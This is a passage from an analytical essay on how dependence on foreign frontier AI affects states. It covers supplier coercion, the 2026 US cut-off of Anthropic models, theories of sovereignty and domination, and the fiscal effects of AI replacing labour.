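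Counting threats matters because the most effective ones never lead to sanctions. Suppose a state threatens 100 targets and 50 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 50, and about 17 of those yield later. A researcher who studies only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of about a third, although the state got its way about 67 times out of 100. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) and found that many disputes end at the threat stage.

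In an earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner found that economic pressure wins larger concessions from allies than from adversaries, even though states use it more readily against adversaries. An adversary expects more disputes to follow, so it worries more than an ally does that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium-extraction plant after American pressure that included threats to withhold financing for its nuclear power stations.

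That case resembles the situation of countries that rely on American AI. South Korea was an ally, depended on the United States for advanced technology and defence, and gave way before Washington carried out its threats. The average success rate for sanctions, which includes many attempts to change hostile governments, therefore probably understates how often the United States could win concessions from allies by threatening their access to AI. But this advantage could shrink over time, because an ally that expects a new demand every year has the same reason to resist as an adversary.

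Premise 3 is plausible when Washington privately asks an ally without a good alternative for something that matters a lot to Washington and requires little sacrifice from the ally. It is much less plausible for large demands. A government would probably accept months of worse AI rather than give up territory or change its constitution.

### Whether companies restrain the state

The bargaining model treats the supplier as a single actor, but the company bears most of the losses and the government gets the concession. If officials counted the company's losses at only 40 per cent, the 25 in the example would become 10, and a concession worth 15 would be enough to make the threat credible, even though the company would want to prevent the coercion.

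Companies have some means of resisting government pressure. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That forced the government to use a formal order, which is slower to prepare and can be challenged in court. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* cites a Reuters report that the heads of Nvidia and Adobe were lobbying for the models' return. Investors were also worried, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models worldwide (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

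But companies also made the state more powerful. Amazon's warning prompted the June order, which affected everyone because Anthropic could not identify foreigners. The government can also punish developers that don't cooperate. It had already declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is difficult if the government might switch off its main product. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share models with the government under its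 voluntary scheme.

The June order was damaging for Washington partly because Americans also lost access to the models. Once developers can verify users' nationality, an order could cut off only the citizens of one country, and domestic opposition would be much weaker.

Companies seem better at shortening a cut-off than at preventing one. That still helps a dependent state, because a three-week cut-off is a much less frightening threat than a three-year one.

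#### Losing customers

Companies' strongest argument is that coercion drives customers away, which the 20 in the example represents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promised access without borders. A Japanese developer, Sakana, advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, expects European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, and argues that misapplied export controls usually encourage foreign competitors.

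Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but frontier models take a long time to train, so Z.ai would have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready anyway. The evidence also consists mostly of announcements. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted by Tom's Hardware, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models. A backup contract reduces what a customer would lose in the next cut-off, but until then the American developer may keep nearly all of that customer's business. The true figure for lost sales could therefore be well below 20, even though the American government still loses some of its power over the customer.

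### Whether China could do the same

China has the legal and political means to control its developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment before release, and that the state holds special shares in leading AI companies. When the United States allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged its developers from buying them, even though they were better than Chinese chips. It could use the same influence to tell a developer to stop serving Japan.

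Cutting off Japan's access to Chinese models would achieve little at present, because the best-known ones are open-weight and Japanese companies could keep using the copies they had downloaded. Many foreigners also run Chinese models on American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. In those data centres, Washington has more power over the supply than Beijing does. The November rule limits Chinese companies' use of these chips, but it does not seem to cover a Brazilian company running a downloaded Chinese model for Brazilian customers.

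China has power over customers who use its developers' remote services, and it could order developers to stop publishing weights. But stopping publication would work slowly, and Chinese developers would lose their main advantage over American ones abroad, which is that nobody can switch their models off. To coerce a country quickly, China would do better to restrict materials such as rare earths, of which it refines about 90 per cent.

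Chinese open-weight models also limit what the United States can demand. A country already running a good one resembles the target in the third row of the table, whose loss from a cut-off is only 8. Washington could still deny it the newest American models, but would have to ask for less in return for access. Beijing's decisions about publishing weights therefore affect how much power Washington has over its allies.

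## What political autonomy is and how dependence reduces it

Premise 4 is that a supplier's power reduces a country's political autonomy even if the supplier never uses it. A country loses some autonomy when another government penalises its choices, or could do so whenever it liked. Expense alone doesn't have this effect. Portugal can't afford a Moon programme, but no other state has forbidden it one. Similarly, Portugal is free to tax American software companies if the only drawback is more expensive software, but it is less free if the US government might respond by switching off the AI in Portuguese hospitals.

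### Sovereignty on paper and in practice

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates four things that people call sovereignty:

- **International legal sovereignty:** other states recognise the state and make treaties with it.
- **Vattelian sovereignty:** no outsider has authority over the state's domestic institutions. The name comes from Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist.
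- **Domestic sovereignty:** the government has accepted authority at home and can control what happens there.
- **Interdependence sovereignty:** the state can control what crosses its borders.

A state can have legal recognition without political autonomy. Eastern European governments had full legal recognition during the Cold War, although the Soviet Union had deeply penetrated their institutions.

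Relying on foreign AI mostly affects a state's control. A health ministry that buys a remote service cannot keep the model running if the supplier stops providing it, but the country can still sign treaties, and no foreign official gives orders inside the ministry. Krasner contrasts states that respond to outside pressure with Czechoslovakia after 1968, whose policies came from institutions and leaders that Moscow had imposed. A government that drops a tax to protect its AI supply is responding to pressure, so in Krasner's terms it may keep its Vattelian sovereignty. Premise 4 therefore describes a milder loss than "loss of sovereignty" suggests.

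States lost autonomy through dependence long before AI. Krasner argues that there was never a golden age of sovereignty. In the nineteenth century, foreign bondholders' committees regulated finances in some Balkan states, and today the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans. Dependence on AI matters most if it gives suppliers influence over more decisions than debt or trade already does.

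Krasner also sorts the ways in which states compromise their sovereignty:

| | Each side's conduct depends on the other's | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ends up worse off | Contract: EU members share authority by treaty | Convention: a state signs a human-rights accord whatever others do |
| Somebody ends up worse off | Coercion: a stronger state threatens a weaker one | Imposition: the Soviet Union installs communist governments |

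An agreement about AI access can look like a contract and still be partly coercive. For Krasner, coercion includes any one-sided move that weakens the other state's bargaining position. A supplier that restricts chip exports to everyone and then offers exceptions to countries that change their policies has made such a move before the talks begin.

### How a government loses choices

Open coercion is the easiest loss of autonomy to recognise, because one party makes a demand and another gives way. Conditions attached to access are harder to judge. If a supplier threatens to withdraw a model that a country already uses, the country can compare the threatened outcome with the access it had before. It has no such baseline for next year's model, because nobody has a customary right to it. A supplier can therefore present a condition on the new model as a generous offer, even though a country that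 refuses will fall behind competitors that accept.

Advance compliance happens before anyone makes a threat. Suppose a privacy law would bring a country 3 units of benefit, and losing its AI supply would do 30 units of harm. A minister who believes the law has more than a one-in-ten chance of provoking a cut-off will drop it. If the true chance is one in fifty, the country has given up 3 units of benefit to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. The supplier gives up nothing for this concession and may never hear about it.

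Advance compliance is hard to prove because a minister who drops a bill out of fear has a reason to blame poor drafting, and the opposition has a reason to call any dropped bill a surrender. A visible reminder of dependence may also frighten a country into reducing it rather than complying. After the June 2026 export order, Canada's prime minister called for diversification.

Trade can also change what a country wants, when firms that profit from a foreign partner lobby their own government to stay friendly with it. A Danish company that has built its products on an American model will probably oppose a Danish law that might upset Washington. Hirschman described this process, and many later scholars call it the "influence effect". He used that phrase for the more direct power that comes from being able to interrupt trade, and Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz in March 2026, applies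 the idea in Hirschman's sense to American tariffs and export controls.

This last process is the least obvious loss of autonomy, because the company's owners and workers are citizens with real interests, and a democracy is supposed to listen to them. The process becomes more troubling if the supplier deliberately cultivates those interests, or if their lobbying makes it politically impossible to switch suppliers later.

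### Whether an unused power reduces freedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person can lose freedom even when nobody interferes. In Pettit's theory, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over whether it does. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave does only what the master permits. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applies this to states, which other states, multinational companies and international bodies can dominate. ("Republican" here refers to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome.)

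Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producer state grants and can withdraw within days, even from allies. On Pettit's view, a state with that power dominates the countries that need the AI, even if it never withdraws access.

The rival view is that only interference reduces freedom. Threats count as interference, but unused power does not. Matthew Kramer defends a version in which people are less free if others would probably stop them.

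#### A kind supplier

On the strict version of the rival view, customers are completely free if their supplier has never cut anyone off and has no wish to. That conclusion seems hasty, because a change of government could change the supplier's wishes. If the chance of a cut-off is 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 46 per cent (1 − 0.97^20). Kramer's version of the view can include this risk.

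Pettit also objects that the customer's ministers must stay on good terms with the supplier, even if the risk were tiny. How much this adds to Kramer's account is debatable. If the ministers never do anything differently as a result, it is hard to say what they have lost. If they do, Kramer can count that loss too, because they are not free to both displease the supplier and keep the AI.

Pettit's view also risks implying that almost every country is dominated, since the United States could badly harm almost any country if it chose to. A sensible response is to treat domination as a matter of degree, which falls as the stronger side stands to lose more by interfering. Leverage over the stronger side then makes a country freer even if the country never uses it.

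#### A protected neighbour

Monaco prospered under French protection for much of the twentieth century. In return, it agreed in a 1918 treaty to exercise its sovereignty in line with French interests. In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle set up customs posts around Monaco, partly because French residents avoided income tax there. The next year, Monaco agreed to let France tax many of them.

For the four decades before that, someone who looked only for interference would have found little wrong. Someone applying Pettit's theory would have identified the danger in advance. Still, a country can benefit from an arrangement that leaves it dominated, and Monaco was probably better off with French protection than without it. Leicht makes a similar judgement in advising middle powers to accept dependence on American AI to avoid exclusion.

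#### A treaty partner

EU members have given a common court authority over some of their laws. When the court rules against a member, it interferes with that member's choices, so on a simple non-interference view every such ruling is a loss of freedom. Pettit's account handles this case better because it considers whether the member has some control over the interference. The member agreed to the rules, has a vote on changing them, helps to appoint the judges and can leave, as the United Kingdom did. The customer of a remote AI service usually has no such control.

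The right to leave an AI agreement is only useful if leaving is feasible. A country might freely sign an agreement while switching suppliers is easy, let AI agents take over its tax office, and find ten years later that it can no longer manage without them. A review every few years, with a tested fallback, would protect the country better than its original consent.

#### What this means for premise 4

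Under Pettit's definition, a state that depends on a supplier with the power described in premise 3 is less free whatever its ministers do, so premise 4 needs almost no further evidence. But this version of the premise doesn't imply that anyone will behave differently. The claims about unrest and war assume that governments, voters or armies will, so they need evidence that dependence changes policy.

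Theorists also disagree about which states can object to domination by outsiders. Pettit thinks only those that represent their people can. *The Domination of States* argues that dominating any state also dominates its people, because it restricts their power to decide how they are governed. This disagreement matters for the Gulf monarchies, which have made some of the largest AI agreements with the United States. If Pettit is right, an American condition that binds an unelected ruler does not wrong the state in the way it would wrong a democracy.

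### Evidence from votes and aid

Votes at the United Nations (UN) are the most common way to measure whether economic ties change foreign policy, because they are public and easy to compare. But General Assembly resolutions on most subjects bind nobody, so a government that changes its vote concedes little.

#### Trade with China

*The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013) compares African and Latin American countries' trade with China from 1992 to 2006 to their votes on human rights in the UN General Assembly. China's position on human rights stayed constant, so any convergence had to come from the other countries changing theirs.

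*Foreign policy and trade*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that a 1 per cent rise in trade with China was associated with 0.02 per cent more convergence with its foreign policy. If that relationship holds for large changes, doubling trade would be associated with about 1.4 per cent more convergence (2^0.02 = 1.014), and a tenfold rise with about 5 per cent more. A typical increase in the importance of the trade to China's partner was associated with 12 per cent more convergence. Countries that traded with China voted with it 8 per cent more often, while countries that received American aid voted against China 3 per cent more often.

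Political alignment could also lead to trade, since Beijing can steer contracts towards governments that already support it. Or a third factor could cause both. For example, a repressive government that Western investors avoid may turn to China for trade and oppose human-rights resolutions for reasons of its own. In The Diplomat, Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) made their advice conditional, urging Washington to revive its trade agenda if closer commercial ties do lead to alignment.

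Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2021), in *International Friends and Enemies*, dealt with this problem by using changes in trade that had other causes. One was China's emergence into the world economy, and another was the falling cost of air travel, which brought some pairs of countries economically closer than others. They found that a country that became more dependent on a partner moved towards it politically, on measures including UN votes, formal alliances and strategic rivalries.

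That is good evidence that dependence can change policy, but it doesn't show why. Ministers may have feared punishment, or exporters may have persuaded them that good relations were profitable. Only the first explanation closely fits premise 4.

Trade dependence probably influences governments more on some issues than on others. Kastner found that countries more dependent on Chinese trade were more likely to recognise China as a market economy, a status that makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on its goods. The evidence was less clear for their positions on Taiwan and Tibet. Governments may adjust technical trade decisions more readily than positions that their voters or allies care about.

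#### Aid to Security Council members

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied a case where a country's vote suddenly becomes valuable. Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Kuziemko and Werker compared the American aid each developing country received in different years from 1946 to 2001, allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends.

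American aid to a country rose by an estimated 59 per cent when it joined the UN Security Council, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The variation between years is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker measured the Council's importance in each year by counting New York Times articles about it. Members received no noticeable extra aid in quiet years and nearly 170 per cent more in the years with the most coverage. A country campaigning for a seat years ahead could not have known that its term would coincide with a war, which suggests that the seat itself brought the extra aid.

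The timing of the aid also makes other explanations less likely. Aid didn't rise in the year before a country's election, and it returned to near its old level after the country left. If membership had only drawn attention to poverty, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

The study measures how much aid members received but not how they voted. Washington may have paid members to change their votes, or it may have rewarded votes they would have cast anyway. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) describes the same difficulty in research on the General Assembly. Early studies of whether aid buys votes had conflicting results, and many later ones treated votes as a cause of aid.

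*The Geoeconomics of Imports* comes closer to measuring influence. It finds that the United States imports more from countries newly elected to the Security Council, mainly when they are swing countries, and that their goods face lower duties. Members whose imports to the United States increase more also vote more closely with it, but the extra trade could be a reward for votes they had already decided on.

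Temporary members of the UN Security Council are more like sellers than victims, because for two years they hold a vote that few other states have, and a superpower pays them for it. Yemen is a better example for premise 4, because the United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq. One such cut could make other governments careful for years, even if no others followed.

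Since 1985, American law has required the State Department to identify important UN votes and has stipulated that aid should reflect how countries vote. Carter and Stone ask in *Democracy and multilateralism* whether democracies support American positions on these votes because they share American views or because they fear losing aid. Vote counts alone can't distinguish what a government wants, how vulnerable it is, and how credible the link between votes and aid is, so their statistical model estimates each one separately.

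Given this research, dependence probably shifts some policies, usually by a small amount. The evidence is weaker that a dependent democracy would give up an alliance or a major law without being asked.

### Access, regulation and values in AI

#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest documented case of a country changing its policies to get AI. In 2023, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips there. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, then started removing Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

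In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to stop American technology from leaking to others. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

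Both sides gained, so this was a contract in Krasner's terms, but the chip licences had weakened the UAE's position before it signed. The UAE gave up some freedom to choose Chinese suppliers but kept trading with China in other goods. It is unclear how much more it would have to give up to keep receiving chips, since Washington can add conditions with each new generation of chips.

Other countries have reason to fear broader conditions. Brookings notes that the draft State Department letter warning partners against "duplicative initiatives" does not mention China, so it could also cover a purely European or Asian project. But the effect on allies is still only a fear. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, and Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led supply-chain pact and China's new AI organisation.

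#### Domestic regulation

In August 2025 President Trump publicly threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In June, Canada had scrapped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The pressure on Canada came from its need to sell goods to Americans, not from its use of American AI.

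New Zealand may be an example of advance compliance. In May 2025 it withdrew a bill for a digital services tax, after Washington threatened tariffs over such taxes in general. The revenue minister said the government had been watching international developments and preferred a global solution. This explanation is consistent with both fear of American tariffs and a real preference for a global agreement.

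There is no comparably clear case of a government abandoning an AI law because it feared losing access to AI. Brookings expects that a coalition of middle powers on AI could face licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security ties. It also warns that countries that avoid every independent project for fear of looking anti-American will end up accepting Washington's priorities. These are forecasts, but sensible ones given the threats Trump has already made.

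A dependent state with a big market can still make rules that its suppliers follow, at least while they value access to its customers more than they dislike the rules. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

#### Values built into models

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 CAISI, an American government agency, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI has an interest in that comparison, but anyone can check for such narratives by asking a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square.

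American models have leanings too. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked a language model questions from international opinion surveys. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Some evidence suggests that a biased model can shift its users' opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their texts and later survey answers moved towards that side. The experiment involved one short task, so it does not show that foreign models change a country's politics over years.

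A foreign model's values reduce a country's autonomy only if the country cannot easily choose different ones. Local engineers can retrain an open-weight model, and a ministry can put the same questions to several models to look for bias. Bias is harder to detect if one foreign model summarises the news, drafts the briefings and recommends the options, because officials then have little independent material to check it against.

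## Whether dependence destabilises a country from within

Premise 5 is that dependence on foreign AI makes a country unstable. The usual argument is that foreign AI takes over work that local people used to do, the fees for the AI go abroad, and the government collects less tax just when more people need its help.

"Unstable" can refer to political discontent or to breakdown. Discontent includes protests, strikes and votes for parties that want to overturn the existing order. Breakdown means a coup, a civil war, or a government that can no longer pay its staff or enforce its laws. A country can have years of discontent without coming near breakdown.

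### How a government could run short

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. When AI replaces a worker, the worker's pay becomes profit, which is taxed less. If that profit goes to a company abroad, the worker's country may collect no tax on it.

Suppose a country's GDP is 100. Wages make up 60, and the government taxes them at 35 per cent. Local profits make up the other 40, and it taxes them at 20 per cent, so it collects 21 + 8 = 29. Employers then replace workers who earned 12 with foreign AI that costs 8.4, and keep the remaining 3.6 as profit. If the country produces as much as before:

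- Tax on wages falls by 12 × 0.35 = 4.2.
- Tax on profits rises by 3.6 × 0.20 = 0.72.
- Total revenue falls by 3.48, or 12 per cent.
- National income falls by 8.4, the fee that goes abroad.

If the government also pays the displaced workers half their old wages, it needs another 6. Its budget shortfall is then about 9.5, a third of what it used to collect.

If the AI developer were a local company, the 8.4 would still be income inside the country. Even at the 20 per cent rate, the government would get back 1.68 of the lost revenue, and it could raise the rate to recover more. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) makes this point about technological progress in general. A government can compensate the losers if the winners live in the same country, but no institution makes the winners in one country compensate the losers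 in another.

American politicians are already discussing how to share the gains from AI at home. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' equity, and President Trump is exploring voluntary government stakes in them. Either plan would pay Americans out of profits that come partly from foreign customers.

### Taxing a foreign developer

The usual taxes collect little from the licence fees that a dependent country's businesses pay to a foreign AI company. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country like the United Kingdom whose AI belongs to a foreign company. The company charges well above its costs and takes the difference out of the country as a licence fee, worth about 13 per cent of output a year. Corporate tax collects almost nothing from the fee because the local business that pays it deducts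 it as an expense.

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40% |

Foreigners end up owning so much because the AI company uses its fees to buy local businesses. The 69 per cent is an extreme case, since this version of the model has no trade in goods and the company can spend its fees only on local assets. The 13 per cent is an assumption about how much the company can overcharge. The ranking of the taxes is more informative than the numbers, and Wossnig finds it holds for different markups.

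The two taxes that work best in the model are hard to impose. Tax treaties cap what a country may withhold from payments to foreigners, and a digital levy invites the kind of American pressure that led Canada to scrap its own. A supplier's power to coerce can therefore worsen a dependent state's budget problem.

A levy may also fall on the wrong people. When the United Kingdom introduced a 2 per cent digital services tax in 2020, Google and Amazon passed it on to British advertisers and sellers. An AI developer with no close competitor could do the same.

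Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the international minimum tax for the most profitable companies. That would help a dependent state only if the rules also changed who gets the money. Under the existing minimum tax, a country where a company has customers but no offices generally receives nothing.

A consumption tax is more promising because it applies to whatever residents buy, regardless of who owns the AI that helped make it. In the example, wages fall by 20 per cent but national income falls by only 8.4 per cent, so spending would probably shrink much less than wages. Korinek and Lockwood (*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, 2026) find that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour, though they expect that more advanced AI could eventually shrink this tax base too. The drawback is that people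 who have just lost their jobs also pay these taxes.

### When the country comes out ahead

The example assumes that the displaced workers never work again, that output doesn't grow and that AI costs 70 per cent of the wages it replaces. Changing any one of these changes the result a lot.

| Case | National income | Revenue before benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −8.4 | −3.5 |
| The fee falls to a tenth of the old wages (1.2) | −1.2 | −2.0 |
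| Workers find new jobs at 75% of their old pay | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Workers find new jobs at their old pay | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| Nobody finds a new job, but AI adds 20 to local profits | +11.6 | +0.5 |

National income recovers once the displaced workers earn 70 per cent of their old pay in new jobs, but government revenue does not recover until they earn 83 per cent. Between those two points, national income is higher than before but revenue is lower. In the last row, national income is much higher and revenue is slightly higher, but the workers still have no jobs. To support them, the government would have to raise taxes on profits, which it can do because these profits are local.

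A fee of 70 per cent is probably too high while developers compete. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026), a study for ASEAN+3's economic research office, reports that the price of AI of a given capability has fallen by more than 90 per cent. It also cites research on American firms that relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT. These firms cut their spending on freelancers and spent only a small fraction of the savings on AI.

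The sums going abroad are still small. Quach and Huang estimate that 12 Asian economies, including Japan, South Korea and Indonesia, spent at most $4.1 billion on OpenAI's services in 2025. The Philippines spent at most about $580 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of its GDP. The estimate leaves out other developers and AI sold as part of cloud contracts, but even ten times as much would be only about 1 per cent of GDP, far below the 8.4 per cent in the example.

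Fees could grow quickly if AI agents took over whole jobs and customers had no alternative. In Wossnig's more extreme scenarios, the licence fee rises from 13 per cent of output to between a quarter and a half. Fees that high require strong versions of premises 1 and 2, because a developer can't charge so much for something its customers can replace.

#### Estimates of the budget problem

Ieong and colleagues simulated an average rich country under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue was roughly flat in the best case and 15 per cent lower in the worst. After subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers, revenue in the worst case was 28 per cent lower. They present these as illustrations, not forecasts.

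The American think tank ITIF (2026) is much less worried. It calculates that labour's share of American income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level, and that growth would make up the loss by the following year. That share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years.

This is a good reason to doubt that American revenue will collapse, but pensions and public salaries normally grow every year along with revenue, so a government whose revenue only stays level still has to cut something or borrow. The calculation is also for the United States, which is home to many of the companies making the profits. The dependent state in the example would need a little over three years of 4 per cent growth to get back to its old revenue.

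#### Whether there will be other jobs

The standard reply to fears about lost work is comparative advantage, the idea that you gain by specialising in what you are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can either do an hour of bookkeeping or earn $50 designing medicines. As long as computing is scarce enough that using it for bookkeeping means giving up that $50, a firm gains by hiring a human bookkeeper for less than $50 an hour.

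The argument shows that there will be work, but not how much it will pay. If computing becomes so plentiful that its next-best use earns only $2, the bookkeeper's wage can't stay much above $2. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes this as the end of labour's special position. Wages rose about twentyfold after the industrial revolution because workers were the scarce input in a growing economy, and they would no longer be scarce if machines could do everything they do.

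Comparative advantage is therefore a strong reply for the next few years, while computing power is scarce and AI still needs people to check its work. It is weak against the view that AI will do nearly all jobs, but if that happened, workers in producer states would lose their bargaining power too.

### Which countries fall behind

Economists mostly expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF study by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would help poorer countries but probably not close the gap. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the short run from data on 56 economies and 16 industries.

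Poorer countries can still gain from AI even if the gap widens. In the central scenario of *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which covers the OECD and G20 economies, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person. After ten years, the country that benefits most would be about 10 per cent richer than without AI, and the one that benefits least about 1 per cent richer. Slow adopters still gain from cheaper imports, though their exporters become less competitive.

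However, the model assumes that the employed share of the population stays constant, so we can't use it to judge whether mass unemployment is coming. It is better evidence about trade than about premise 5.

Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, are more pessimistic about the early years. In their model, emerging economies adopt AI later and at first grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive. The divergence is temporary but could last a long time. Within countries, older people who own assets gain at the expense of younger people who rely on wages.

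These studies are mainly about how well countries can use AI, which has little to do with who owns it. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), for example, recommends investing in people's ability to learn and apply new technology, especially in countries below a certain threshold of human capital. Singapore, Japan and South Korea score above 70 out of 100 on the IMF's index of AI preparedness, as does the United States, although they get most of their frontier AI from abroad. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that only about 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds in some rich ones. The poorest countries are falling behind because they use so little AI, which is close to the exclusion that Leicht fears.

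#### Losing export markets

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how AI could make a whole country poorer in absolute terms. AI can reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many developing countries sell. If foreign buyers need less of them, the country's exports fetch lower prices and pay for fewer imports. They add that developing countries often have limited scope to compensate those who lose out.

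The Philippines is the country to watch because it sells call-centre and office work to foreign companies. Quach and Huang report that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, around 20 per cent more than in 2022. But new job advertisements fell to less than half their 2022 peak by 2024, and the industry association has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is slightly below the 2025 level, so even the pessimistic forecast is for stagnation rather than collapse.

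A young Filipino who can't find a call-centre job has lost out because American companies use AI, not because the Philippines depends on foreign AI. Replacing ChatGPT with a Filipino model wouldn't bring those companies back as customers.

#### Producer states may be hit first

Rich countries have more office jobs of the kind AI can do. A study that Quach and Huang cite found that in high-income countries, job advertisements in the more vulnerable occupations fell by 5.8 per cent relative to those in other occupations, and that the fall was smaller elsewhere. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than in the least exposed ones, after allowing for changes at individual firms.

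AI may not be the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. Windfall Trust describes research in which remote work predicted the fall much better than AI did, though other papers contradict this finding.

Domestic ownership can also worsen inequality within a country. Wossnig ran the model again with a domestic owner, as in the United States. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, was 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner was abroad, because the people getting rich now lived in the country. Americans could tax those people but would also be subject to their political influence.

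### Whether governments would need their citizens less

A different argument for premise 5 concerns what a government needs from its people. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources other than its citizens, such as oil, so it has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. It can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments educate and listen to their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, governments would lose much of that incentive. Handing out the profits to citizens wouldn't solve the problem, because they would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

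As an argument about money, this fits a producer state much better than a dependent one. The dependent state in the example receives no AI profits. It pays 8.4 to a foreign company and loses an eighth of its revenue, so it needs its remaining taxpayers more than before. The rentier argument therefore implies that it should listen to them more carefully, though perhaps not to the people who have lost their jobs.

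Some countries could still receive outside income of the kind the argument requires. A government could earn large fees by hosting foreign data centres, or a poor country could come to rely on donors who share the benefits of AI.

The part of the argument about workers and soldiers could apply to any country. A government could rent foreign AI to process its paperwork, watch its opponents and plan police operations. It would then need fewer cooperative officials, but it would rely on the supplier for the work they used to do. If it came to need those systems to stay in power, the supplier could threaten its survival by withdrawing them.

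Still, a government that ignores its citizens isn't necessarily unstable. The political scientist Benjamin Smith studied developing countries from 1960 to 1999 and found that regimes with oil wealth tended to last longer. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) even doubt that oil makes countries less democratic, because they generally found no such effect when they compared each country with its own past. The rentier argument is mainly a reason to worry about citizens' power over their government, and gives little support to the claim that dependence causes unrest.

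### What earlier economic shocks did

No country has yet had a shock like the one in the example, so the best evidence comes from other sudden losses of income. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, used data from 1957 to 2007 to test whether changes in the world prices of developing countries' commodity exports led to coups or civil wars. A small coffee exporter can't control the price of coffee, so a fall in the price cuts its income for reasons unrelated to its own politics.

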